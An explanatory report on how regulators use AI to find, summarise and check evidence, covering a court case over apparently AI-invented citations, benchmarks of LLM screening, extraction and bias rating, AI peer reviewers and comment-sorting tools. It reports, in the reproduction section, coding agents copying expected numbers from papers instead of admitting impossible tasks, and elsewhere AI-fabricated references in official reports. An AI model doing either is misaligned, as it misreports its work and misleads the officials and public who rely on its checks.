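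The notices cited seven articles. Kate Talmor, named in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) as one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked for them and reported that she could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be completely invented. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

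The real articles that resemble HHS's citations would have given it little support, according to the plaintiffs' brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026). HHS cited one article on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the similar real article analysed infections among adults with several sexual partners. HHS cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviewed how well various methods of family planning work. The plaintiffs infer from this pattern that someone probably used AI to draft the notices.

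In *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), government lawyers stressed that courts must defer to agencies and argued that they could not fully discuss the merits at such short notice. Their argument that the policy was reasonable did not address the citations.

On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the policy. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he found it remarkable that the notices cited studies that appear not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

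That is weaker than a finding that HHS used AI. Nobody has established that it did, and people also invent references and misremember journals. Cooper quoted the figures for faulty citations from Talmor's sworn statement, which HHS had not rebutted, and did not count them independently. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) credits the count to Cooper, and also reports that HHS did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment. Cooper did not decide the separate legal questions of whether an agency must disclose its use of AI and how far a court should presume that officials did their work properly.

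The citations take up only a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and HHS would probably have lost without them. Cooper applied the *State Farm* test and found several other likely faults:

- HHS told applicants to avoid content that "normalizes" teenage sex, without defining the term.
- It required abstinence teaching across the board and didn't address evidence that programmes teaching only abstinence are ineffective.
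- It required body literacy in programmes that must already have proved effective, while admitting a "near absence" of standards for teaching it.
- It abandoned earlier policies without acknowledging the change, and its main notice no longer mentioned the expert review that HHS had used to identify effective programmes.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all the teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy. The notices required both topics. Cooper thought the lawyer's reading might be sensible but refused to consider it because it came from the lawyer rather than HHS.

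The case is also a limited precedent for rules because it concerned grant notices. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts these from notice and comment, so HHS had no duty to show the public the articles in advance or answer objections to them. An agency that cited invented studies in a proposed rule would also be bound by the court decisions on disclosure. A commenter could ask for the missing articles, and the agency would have to produce them, stop relying on them or explain why it didn't need them.

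Cooper reached only tentative conclusions, without the full record of how HHS made its decision. Under Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the block lasts until a final ruling, and HHS can appeal. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants because it was unclear whether that power belonged instead to the court that hears contract claims against the government.

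The plaintiffs found the faulty references in about three weeks, because there were only seven and anyone can look up an article. A rule like the solvent limit may cite hundreds of studies. It would take far longer to discover that a real paper on rats doesn't support the sentence that cites it, and longer still to find a copying error in a meta-analysis. If no litigant had looked, the court's ordinary procedure would not have exposed even the two articles that appear to be invented.

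On 2 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to have the programme's funds held. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September, shows the two sides still arguing about that request and no appeal or final ruling. By then, government lawyers in a different grant case were distinguishing it from this decision. *Defendants' Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in that case, includes a section headed "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks".

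## How reliable is AI at finding and summarising studies for regulators?

Agencies are using AI to find studies and copy out their results, and mistakes in this work are harder to notice than an invented reference. EPA uses AI software to screen literature and extract data for its chemical assessments. It is also investigating whether it could use generative AI for more tasks, such as evaluating studies, according to Watford (2025), *AI tools used in EPA’s Systematic Review Process*.

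A systematic review is a literature review that follows a stated protocol. Its five steps are searching for studies, screening them for relevance, extracting data, judging how likely each study is to be biased, and synthesising the results. In the best tests of 2025 and 2026, AI matched or beat human reviewers at screening and extraction, but it did worse at judging bias in the kind of study EPA often relies on.

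### Search and screening

AI agents can turn a plain-language question into a set of database searches and run them. Cochrane, best known for its reviews of medical treatments, has reproduced guidance from March 2026 under which these tools are acceptable for an early look at the literature but not for the formal search. The results depend heavily on which sources the agent can reach. An agent without access to a toxicology database would miss any study that appears only there, and the loss would be hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of existing studies.

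Screening is easier to measure. Researchers take a finished review, give an LLM the same abstracts and calculate what share of the relevant studies it keeps. This is the tool's recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity.

The most impressive result comes from a system called otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, in which otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies and graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers' 81.7% is low but believable, since Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, cite a trial in which people screening abstracts on their own missed 13% of the relevant studies. That is a good reason to have two people screen each abstract.

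Otto-SR's developers then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and in most of the reviews it did not wrongly exclude any. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. After people checked the output, the new data made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed the significance in one.

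However, the developers ran this test themselves. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the team, led by Toronto medical student Christian Cao, had not released it to the public as of 2026. Outsiders therefore can't easily try it on reviews of their own choosing.

Results from other LLMs vary a lot. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. The prompt matters as much as the model. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts with open models, on reviews published after the models' training data ended. On average, the models kept 83.6% of the eligible studies, with a spread of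 17 percentage points either side.

The score also depends on what researchers count as the right answer. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* used GPT-4o to screen studies for a review of treatments for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. GPT-4o kept every study the human reviewers included in the end. But in some batches it kept only 58% of the abstracts they had passed at the first stage, presumably because people let doubtful abstracts through and reject them after reading the full paper. The final list is the better standard for a regulator because it contains the studies that would affect the result.

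Newer models seem to do better. On the same sample of abstracts, Llama 3.3 had a recall of 67.5% and its successor, Llama 4 Scout, had 80%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*. Neither score was high enough to let the model exclude studies unaided. Most published tests use models that are a year or more old by publication, so they probably understate what current models can do. They also provide little evidence about the version an agency would use.

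### How many abstracts must someone read to check a tool?

Suppose EPA's search for studies of the solvent returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. An LLM with 95% recall would miss 10 of them. EPA wouldn't know the recall in advance, so its staff would have to measure it. They could judge a random sample of abstracts themselves and check whether the LLM had kept the ones they considered relevant.

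If the true recall is 95%, the LLM has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of keeping every one of 59 relevant abstracts. So if EPA checks 59 relevant abstracts and finds that the LLM missed none, it can say with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. But only one abstract in 50 is relevant, so staff would have to read about 2,950 abstracts, nearly a third of the total, to find 59 relevant ones.

The test is also hard to pass. A tool with 98% recall would have only a 30% chance of finding all 59 relevant abstracts. EPA could make the test fairer by allowing a miss or two, but it would then need a larger sample to be equally confident.

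| Misses allowed | Relevant abstracts needed | Abstracts to read | Chance that a tool with 98% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 55% |

Testing a tool on a review that people have already finished takes less work. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, most of whom work for Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, did this in *Batch Size Effects on Mid-2025 State-of-the-Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on 790 records from a Cochrane review. These happened to include 93 relevant records, the minimum for a test that allows one miss. However, the review was about stem cell treatment for heart attacks, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of how well the tool handles rat studies of a solvent, which may lie outside its applicability domain.

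Recall also counts every missed study equally. Suppose 12 of the 200 relevant solvent studies concern infants, and the LLM misses 10 of the 200. Its recall is 95% whichever 10 it misses. If it misses them at random, on average fewer than one will be a study of infants. But if all 10 are studies of infants, missed because they describe exposure in different words, EPA will be left with two studies of the group that may need the most protection.

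Errors that cluster like this are a particular danger with software, because an LLM applies the same badly worded criterion to all 10,000 abstracts, whereas a tired person skips them more or less at random. *PARIS* (2026) cites a test of 18 LLMs in which the results depended strongly on how the reviewers had worded the eligibility criteria. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that LLMs do markedly worse at extracting data from non-English texts. An auditor should therefore check what the missed studies have in common as well as how many there are.

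### Extracting the data

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most realistic comparisons, made within six reviews that were still in progress. Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified them in one group, while people did all the work in the other. Judges who didn't know which method had produced an answer then assessed 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

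The AI-assisted method was right 91.0% of the time and the human-only method 89.0%. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with AI assistance and 2.7% without it, and the most common mistake in both groups was missing an item altogether. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The versions of Claude were already old (2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet), so a current model might do better. But the test measured a person working with an LLM, so it provides little evidence of how well Claude would have done alone.

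Otto-SR did the work alone, and its developers report 93.1% accuracy on 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7% for people.

These averages include many easy items, such as the country where a study took place. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* separated background items from outcomes. ChatGPT-4o extracted 81.6% of the background items without error, but only 64.4% of the outcomes. The solvent's harmless dose, on which the legal limit depends, is an outcome.

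Results expressed in words are harder still to extract. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) tested an LLM on a complex review with two versions of the instructions. The LLM got 83% of the citation details right with one version and 100% with the other, but only 10% and 16% of the items about key findings. Part of the gap may come from the task, because two people would also choose different passages to represent a paper's main finding. But the LLM's choices also differed between versions. It found 24 of the human reviewer's chosen passages across the two versions, but only one of these with both.

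One remedy is to use two different LLMs and accept an answer only if they agree. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that a single LLM was about 80% accurate, while GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus were 94% accurate when they agreed. The rate of invented data fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. People would still have to settle the disagreements, but they could focus on the items most likely to be wrong.

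### Judging bias

Reviewers also have to decide how far to trust each study. They usually answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether the researchers measured exposure accurately and whether something else could explain the result.

Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, tested LLMs on 128 studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that can harm health. For each study, two experienced reviewers answered eight questions on a scale from "low" to "high" risk of bias, then agreed on a final rating. The LLMs received the same guidance, along with the passages the reviewers had picked out. GPT-5-mini gave exactly the agreed rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% and 91.4% for the two reviewers' own first ratings. If "low" and "probably low" are counted as the same rating, GPT-5-mini's agreement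 rises to 91.9%.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers had rated 924 of the 1,007 items "low" and another 58 "probably low". A program that answered "low" every time would have scored 92% on exact matches and 98% on the looser measure. It would also have been useless, because it would have missed all 25 items rated "probably high". GPT-5-mini recognised 15 of those 25. In most of its other mistakes, it was stricter than the reviewers, which is safer if a person checks the flagged items but could lead an agency to discount sound studies if nobody does.

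GPT-5-mini was also inconsistent. The team had it rate every item five times, and all five ratings matched for only 62% of items. Google's Gemini 3 gave similar results. The team used a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to help write its analysis code, but did not test it on the rating task.

LLMs can also err in the other direction and rate studies too generously. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o credited clinical trials with safeguards that the papers never described, apparently because a trial was described as randomised or took place at a well-known hospital. An agency that wanted to correct for an LLM's bias would first have to find out whether the LLM rated that kind of study too harshly or too generously.

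Human reviewers' judgements are a poor benchmark for this step. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites research in which experienced reviewers using a standard tool for judging clinical trials scored 0.16 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM that disagrees with one such reviewer may be no worse than a second reviewer.

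The choice of statistic can also make agreement look better than it is. Otto-SR scored up to 0.98 for agreement on bias, using a measure called Gwet's AC2. GPT-5-mini scored 0.88 on the same measure for the PFAS ratings, even though it got only 64.5% of them exactly right. Anyone comparing tools should ask for the raw counts, especially for the few studies that people considered seriously flawed.

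### Errors that accuracy scores don't count

After these steps, someone has to work out what the studies show together. James Thomas, who helped write the main guidance on AI in evidence reviews, and Kaitlyn Hair write in their slides *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that "Summarisation is not synthesis". Suppose seven small studies find no liver damage from the solvent and one large study finds some. A summary might fairly report that most studies found no harm, but a synthesis would involve checking whether the seven were large enough to detect the damage, and might lead to the opposite conclusion.

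A summary can also overstate a single paper's findings. If the toxicologist wrote that the solvent damaged the livers of male rats at high doses, the summary "the solvent causes liver damage" leaves out the sex, the species and the dose. A summary can also leave out a caveat. The epidemiologists might have warned that people in the contaminated towns drank more alcohol, and a two-sentence summary of their paper could give the raised risk correctly but omit the warning. A test that only compares the summary's numbers with the paper's would not detect the omission.

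Software that only checks whether a reference exists would miss a real paper cited for something it doesn't say. The judge in *Hennepin County v. HHS* suspected that some references had this problem. To catch it, a person has to open the paper and find the passage, which is much quicker if the agency requires AI-drafted summaries to cite the supporting sentence or table for every claim.

### Invented references in official reports

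In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS soon reported that some of the studies it cited did not exist, and The Washington Post found references that appeared to come from AI. HealthDay reported that at least 21 of the links in the first version's 522 scientific footnotes were dead. Dead links are weak evidence that a study was invented, because web pages move, but a nonexistent study can't have informed the report's conclusions. The administration posted a corrected version and referred to "formatting errors", as quoted in Pulse Augur's *Governments grapple with AI hallucinations in policy and reports*.

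In April 2026, South Africa's government released a draft national policy on AI for public comment. News24 reported on 25 April that the draft cited fictitious research, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it within days. According to Scroll.in, at least six of the draft's 67 sources were fabricated. Scroll.in describes this as the first time a government has withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying "It's a major embarrassment". He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them.

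The department planned to revise the draft and ask for comments again, but gave no date, according to The Next Web. The law firm Fasken expected the substance to change little, because the draft built on a 2024 policy framework that was still in place (Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026)). If so, the policy depended little on the invented sources. That is a smaller fault than basing a policy on them, but it suggests that the drafters chose the policy before looking for evidence.

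In 2025 Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for Australia's employment department cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had charged the department about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

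In all three cases, outsiders found the problem after publication, although a small team could have checked a few hundred references beforehand in a day or two.

### What do review organisations ask of users?

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). More than 30 authors from review organisations around the world contributed to it. It first appeared in 2024 and now consists of three papers, which cover recommendations for each role, building and testing tools, and choosing and using them.

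In November 2025 Cochrane and three similar organisations (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) supported RAISE in a joint position statement. It lets authors use AI if they can demonstrate that this won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. The authors remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI. If AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or biased, the authors must report:

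- the tool, its version and the date they used it
- what they used it for
- the evidence that it works, both generally and for this particular review
- any interest they have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations and how these might affect the review

Under the statement, developers should also publish how they trained and tested their tools. Reviewers should consider evaluations by independent experts "whenever available", but the statement does not require such an evaluation. Regulators do not have to follow the statement, but Thomas and Hair presented the same expectations in April 2026 to a National Academies committee that is updating its standards.

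Thomas and Hair distinguish between verifying an AI's output and validating the tool. A person can verify a drafted paragraph by reading and correcting it, but checking 9,800 rejected abstracts would mean repeating the screening. Under RAISE, reviewers should therefore measure the tool's performance within their own review when they use it for screening, extraction or judging bias. The solvent example describes this kind of audit, and the work involved explains why reviewers might be tempted to rely on someone else's test.

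There is also no agreement on what score is good enough. Cochrane is trying to find out in a study called CESAR, which compares AI tools with human-only work in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* sets out the rules for dropping a tool. A screening tool must be dropped if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, and a tool also fails if more than 3% of items contain a major error.

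These limits come mainly from a survey of users' expectations, which seem to be higher for software than for other people. In the 2025 comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, people working alone found 86.5% of the data items and people working with Claude found 89.4%, so both would have failed the extraction test. It would be odd to reject a tool for missing items that people miss more often, although a strict limit may still be right for a tool that thousands of reviewers will use, because its mistakes would recur in all their reviews.

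Cochrane chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and expected results in the latter part of 2026. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the research organisations involved, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. The disclosure helps, but a study meant to set the standard for validation would be more convincing without that financial tie.

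### How do EPA and EFSA check their own tools?

EFSA regularly searches for new studies on the safety of plants, animals and microbes altered by recent genetic techniques. *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (Ardizzone, Barizzone and colleagues, 2026) describes how EFSA tested a screening program before using it. The program is a classifier that learns from labelled examples, but the same procedure would work for an LLM.

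EFSA had 4,472 records that two people had already screened for earlier reports, 122 of them relevant. It trained the program on 80% of the relevant records and a sample of the irrelevant ones, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 15 times with different random samples. The program found more than 92% of the relevant records and rejected about 94% of the irrelevant ones. EFSA considered this good enough for the program to replace one of the two human readers, but not both.

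For the search on plants, the program and the human reader disagreed about 43 of 650 records. A third reviewer settled these and sided with the human reader in 28. The program had wrongly rejected 12 records, though only one proved relevant when someone read the full paper. This is reassuring, and it helps that EFSA tested the program on the same subject. But the comparison reveals only disagreements, so nobody would have noticed if the program and the human reader had both rejected a relevant study.

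EFSA has been exploring AI since 2017 and aims to have "human-centric" AI in its handling of evidence by 2027.

EPA has used a program that learns from reviewers' decisions as they work and moves the abstracts most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. Under an EPA procedure on the National Academies website, two people screen each reference and a third settles any conflict. Reviewers first practise on a standard set of references and compare their answers with those of senior staff. Reviewers save time by stopping before the end of the list, but *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* found that they lack validated rules for when to stop. If they stop too early, they miss the studies that the program ranked lowest, which are likely to have something in common.

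In 2024, EPA scientists and others published a plan to compare data extraction using Dextr, a partly automated tool, with fully manual extraction. *Proof-of-concept for using machine learning to facilitate data extraction* says Dextr has to match or exceed the manual method on recall and on precision (the share of extracted items that are correct).

EPA is also developing an "AI Chemist Assistant" to scan and summarise data on industrial chemicals. Environmental Health News' *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews* reports that EPA's policy requires people to verify all AI-generated conclusions. A person who compares a summary with the papers it cites can catch a wrong dose or a missing caveat, but will not find a study the tool left out.

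## Can AI check evidence on a regulator's behalf?

An agency could also use AI to check evidence that other people produced. AI agents are now good at rerunning an analysis if they have its data and code. They are less consistent at reviewing papers, and it is hard to tell how well they sort public comments.

### Rerunning an analysis

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs, read the error messages and try again. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents could reproduce 221 results from 54 papers, given the original data and code. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code reproduced every requested result for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or because the code pointed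 to a folder on the author's own computer, while Claude Code fixed such problems every time. In a similar test in 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks.

The researchers chose results that had come out the same in three manual runs, so they measured whether an agent can run working code, not whether it notices errors in the code. If the programming error that auditors found in the Six Cities study had been in one of these papers, an agent could have run the code correctly and reproduced the wrong number.

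Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. But when the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code recognised an impossible task only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead. An agency should therefore hide the published result until the agent has given its own. Alizadeh and colleagues could also word the request in a way that nudged the agents into looking for an analysis that matched the published result, so if an EPA official asks an agent to "confirm" a solvent estimate, its confirmation may be very weak evidence that the estimate is right.

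An earlier experiment did test whether AI helps people find real errors. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which either worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance. Teams without AI and assisted teams reproduced published results about equally often (94% and 91%), and AI-led teams did so far less often. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* reports that teams without AI found 0.7 more major errors per team than the assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led ones. ChatGPT was much weaker then, and the AI-led teams' low reproduction rate is clearly out of date. The gap in finding errors may have closed too, but a test that uses only working code can't show whether it has.

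If the authors share data but no code, the agent has to write its own analysis from the paper's description. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents could reconstruct a large share of published results this way, and that many discrepancies arose because the paper had left out a detail. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that agents reached the original study's qualitative conclusions without the code but matched its exact estimates only with it. For the solvent, the exact estimate determines the limit. A mismatch could still help EPA, because it might show that the paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce. Agents can do little if the authors share no data, as was true of most papers in the SCORE programme's sample.

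### Reviewing a paper

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They misquoted cited papers, altered numbers and equations, and made parts of a paper contradict each other, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI reviewers then assessed the papers. The table shows the share of errors found by each of six reviewers.

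| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Machine learning, all errors | Astrophysics, citation errors | Machine learning, citation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 28.8% | 34.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
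| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It combines several LLMs, checks equations with algebra software and numbers with code, and must open the cited papers before judging a citation.

Claude Code found about twice as many errors in astrophysics papers when it had detailed instructions as when it had a one-sentence request for a referee report. Given the short request, it read each paper and replied, but the detailed instructions led the same model to write and run 21 scripts to check the papers' calculations. An agency that discloses only which AI it used therefore reveals little about how good the check was.

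Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. This mattered less in machine learning, probably because the models' training data covered that literature well. The data is unlikely to cover the literature on an obscure solvent as thoroughly, so an agency would do better to require its software to open each source than to make this optional.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly wrong. But among the stronger systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

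This test covered errors that a reader can point to on the page. It did not cover missing control groups, unsuitable experiments or doubtful interpretations, which often matter most in a toxicology study. AI reviewers have done worse on errors of reasoning. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27% of the errors. That system runs on a small model, but a rival built on a much larger one found only 21%. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review, so an agency has good reason to keep the notes.

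Human reviewers miss errors too. In the medical journal test described earlier, they found 29% of the planted errors on average. The human and AI tests used different papers and errors, so their results can't be used to rank people against AI. But AI seems good enough to supplement human peer review by checking sums, equations and inconsistencies, which would give experts more time to examine the study's design. Asking AI specifically for errors also helps. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 was better at finding flaws when researchers told it to look for them than when they asked for a general review.

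AI already writes some peer reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that detection software flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for one machine-learning conference as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and the rate may be different at toxicology journals. OMB's guidelines let agencies presume that a result is objective because independent experts have reviewed it for a journal. If an expert had a chatbot write the review, the agency would be relying on an AI check that it had neither chosen nor tested.

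### Sorting public comments

An agency must answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, and finding them can take a lot of work. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that few proposals attract more than 100,000 comments, and that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Legally, a comment matters if it makes a substantive point, and few comments in the largest files do.

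The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The government's inventory entry for the tool, HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, dates the project to July 2023, when CDC proposed changes to its foreign quarantine rules. The entry marks the documentation of the training and evaluation data as "missing or not available" and lists "N/A" for compliance with the Information Quality Act. CDC may have tested the tool, but an outsider couldn't tell how well it performed.

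Knowing a commenter's stance is also of limited use. Suppose an engineer writes that EPA is right to limit the solvent but that its model treats a solid as a gas. Software could correctly label this comment "supports" and hide the objection that might overturn the rule in court. A second CDC tool seems safer because it only groups similar comments. According to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, staff still review every comment by hand, so a software error may slow them down but shouldn't hide a comment.

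The US Department of Transportation's "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer" categorises and synthesises comments for staff to review. The department's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* promises a "more comprehensive assimilation of every stakeholder's input" but gives no test results. Lee reports that the department uses agentic AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. An earlier prototype for fuel economy rules labelled each comment as legal, compliance, economics, technology or other. The department's *Categorizing Public Comments for CAFE Rulemakings* says that the prototype was not meant to remove people from the process and that it left people to check its results.

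The British government has published much more about its tool, Consult. Consult proposes a list of themes for each consultation question, officials edit the list, and an LLM then assigns themes to every response. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Incubator, the government unit that built Consult, ran the test itself.

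The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of correct themes that Consult found with the share of its themes that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's answer unchanged for 73% of responses, and pairs of reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

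That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. Suppose two reviewers each change 27% of Consult's answers, independently of each other, so each agrees with Consult 73% of the time. Both leave an answer alone only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Even if they made the same change whenever they both changed an answer, they would agree with each other only about 61% of the time. Consult would seem closer to the reviewers than they are to each other even if both had overlooked many of its mistakes. A fairer test would have people assign themes without seeing Consult's.

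The scores also varied in ways that are hard to explain. On responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against reviewers in one round and about 0.86 in the next.

The evaluation is more convincing on which themes were common. Reviewers' changes moved each theme by an average of only half a place in the ranking, though that calculation excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Excluding them is reasonable if ministers want to know what most people think. But a US agency can lose in court over a single unanswered objection, as EPA did over the chemical that its model wrongly treated as a gas, and such an objection would probably be among the excluded themes.

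### How could an agency test a comment summary?

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (April 2026), Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at the group Governing for Impact, suggests two ways an agency could test an LLM's summaries of public comments. The agency could back-test the LLM by having it summarise the comments on past rules and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis from the time. It could also check the LLM's summary of comments on a new rule against a sample of comments that staff had independently judged to be significant. Ascher doubts, however, whether AI should summarise large comment files at all.

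The doubt comes from a more general principle that agencies shouldn't use an LLM's output if verifying it would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check an LLM's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but it is much harder to check that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision. An official can compare a one-paragraph summary with the comment it describes in a few minutes, but would have to read the whole file to confirm that the LLM left out nothing important.

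Back-testing partly avoids this problem because people have already read the old files. However, agencies publish their responses to comments, so the answers may be in an LLM's training data. The agency's analysis may also have missed something. It would help to include rules that a court struck down because the agency had ignored a comment, and check whether the LLM finds that comment.

Sampling works only if staff choose the sample well. Suppose 20,000 people comment on the solvent limit and five of the comments contain a serious technical objection. A random sample of 500 would have only about a 12% chance of including any of the five. Staff would do better to start with comments that attach data or come from engineers and toxicologists. They could also add a few invented objections to a copy of the file and check whether the summary includes them.

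The test should use the same instructions as the real work. Aida points out in *Ticking the Boxes* that an agency could tell an LLM to "rebut and reject all critical comments", whereas a person assigned to write the rebuttals might develop doubts while writing them. Ascher wants the officials who review an LLM's output to see the instructions that produced it. Even an accurate summary is a poor substitute for reading the best comments in full. An agency would have time to read them if the software first grouped the thousands of near-identical comments.

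Sorting public comments by hand wasn't perfect either. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories.

### Is a second AI an independent check?

If one AI misses an error, an agency might hope that another will find it. This depends on whether they miss the same errors.

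Suppose a set of studies contains 1,000 errors and two AI checkers each miss 100 of them. If their misses are independent, the second will miss 10 of the 100 that the first missed, so 1% of the errors will pass both checks. But if the two AIs are similar, the second might miss 60 of those 100, and 6% of the errors will pass both, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

| Second checker | Share of all errors it misses | Misses among the first AI's 100 | Errors that pass both |
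|---|---|---|---|
| AI with independent misses | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| AI with similar blind spots | 10% | 60 | 6% |
| Person with independent misses | 30% | 30 | 3% |

In this invented example, a person who misses three times as many errors as the second AI is still the better second checker if the two AIs tend to miss the same errors. In practice, people's misses won't be fully independent of an AI's, since both find subtle errors harder to catch. To find out how much a second checker adds, an agency should measure how many of the first checker's misses it catches.

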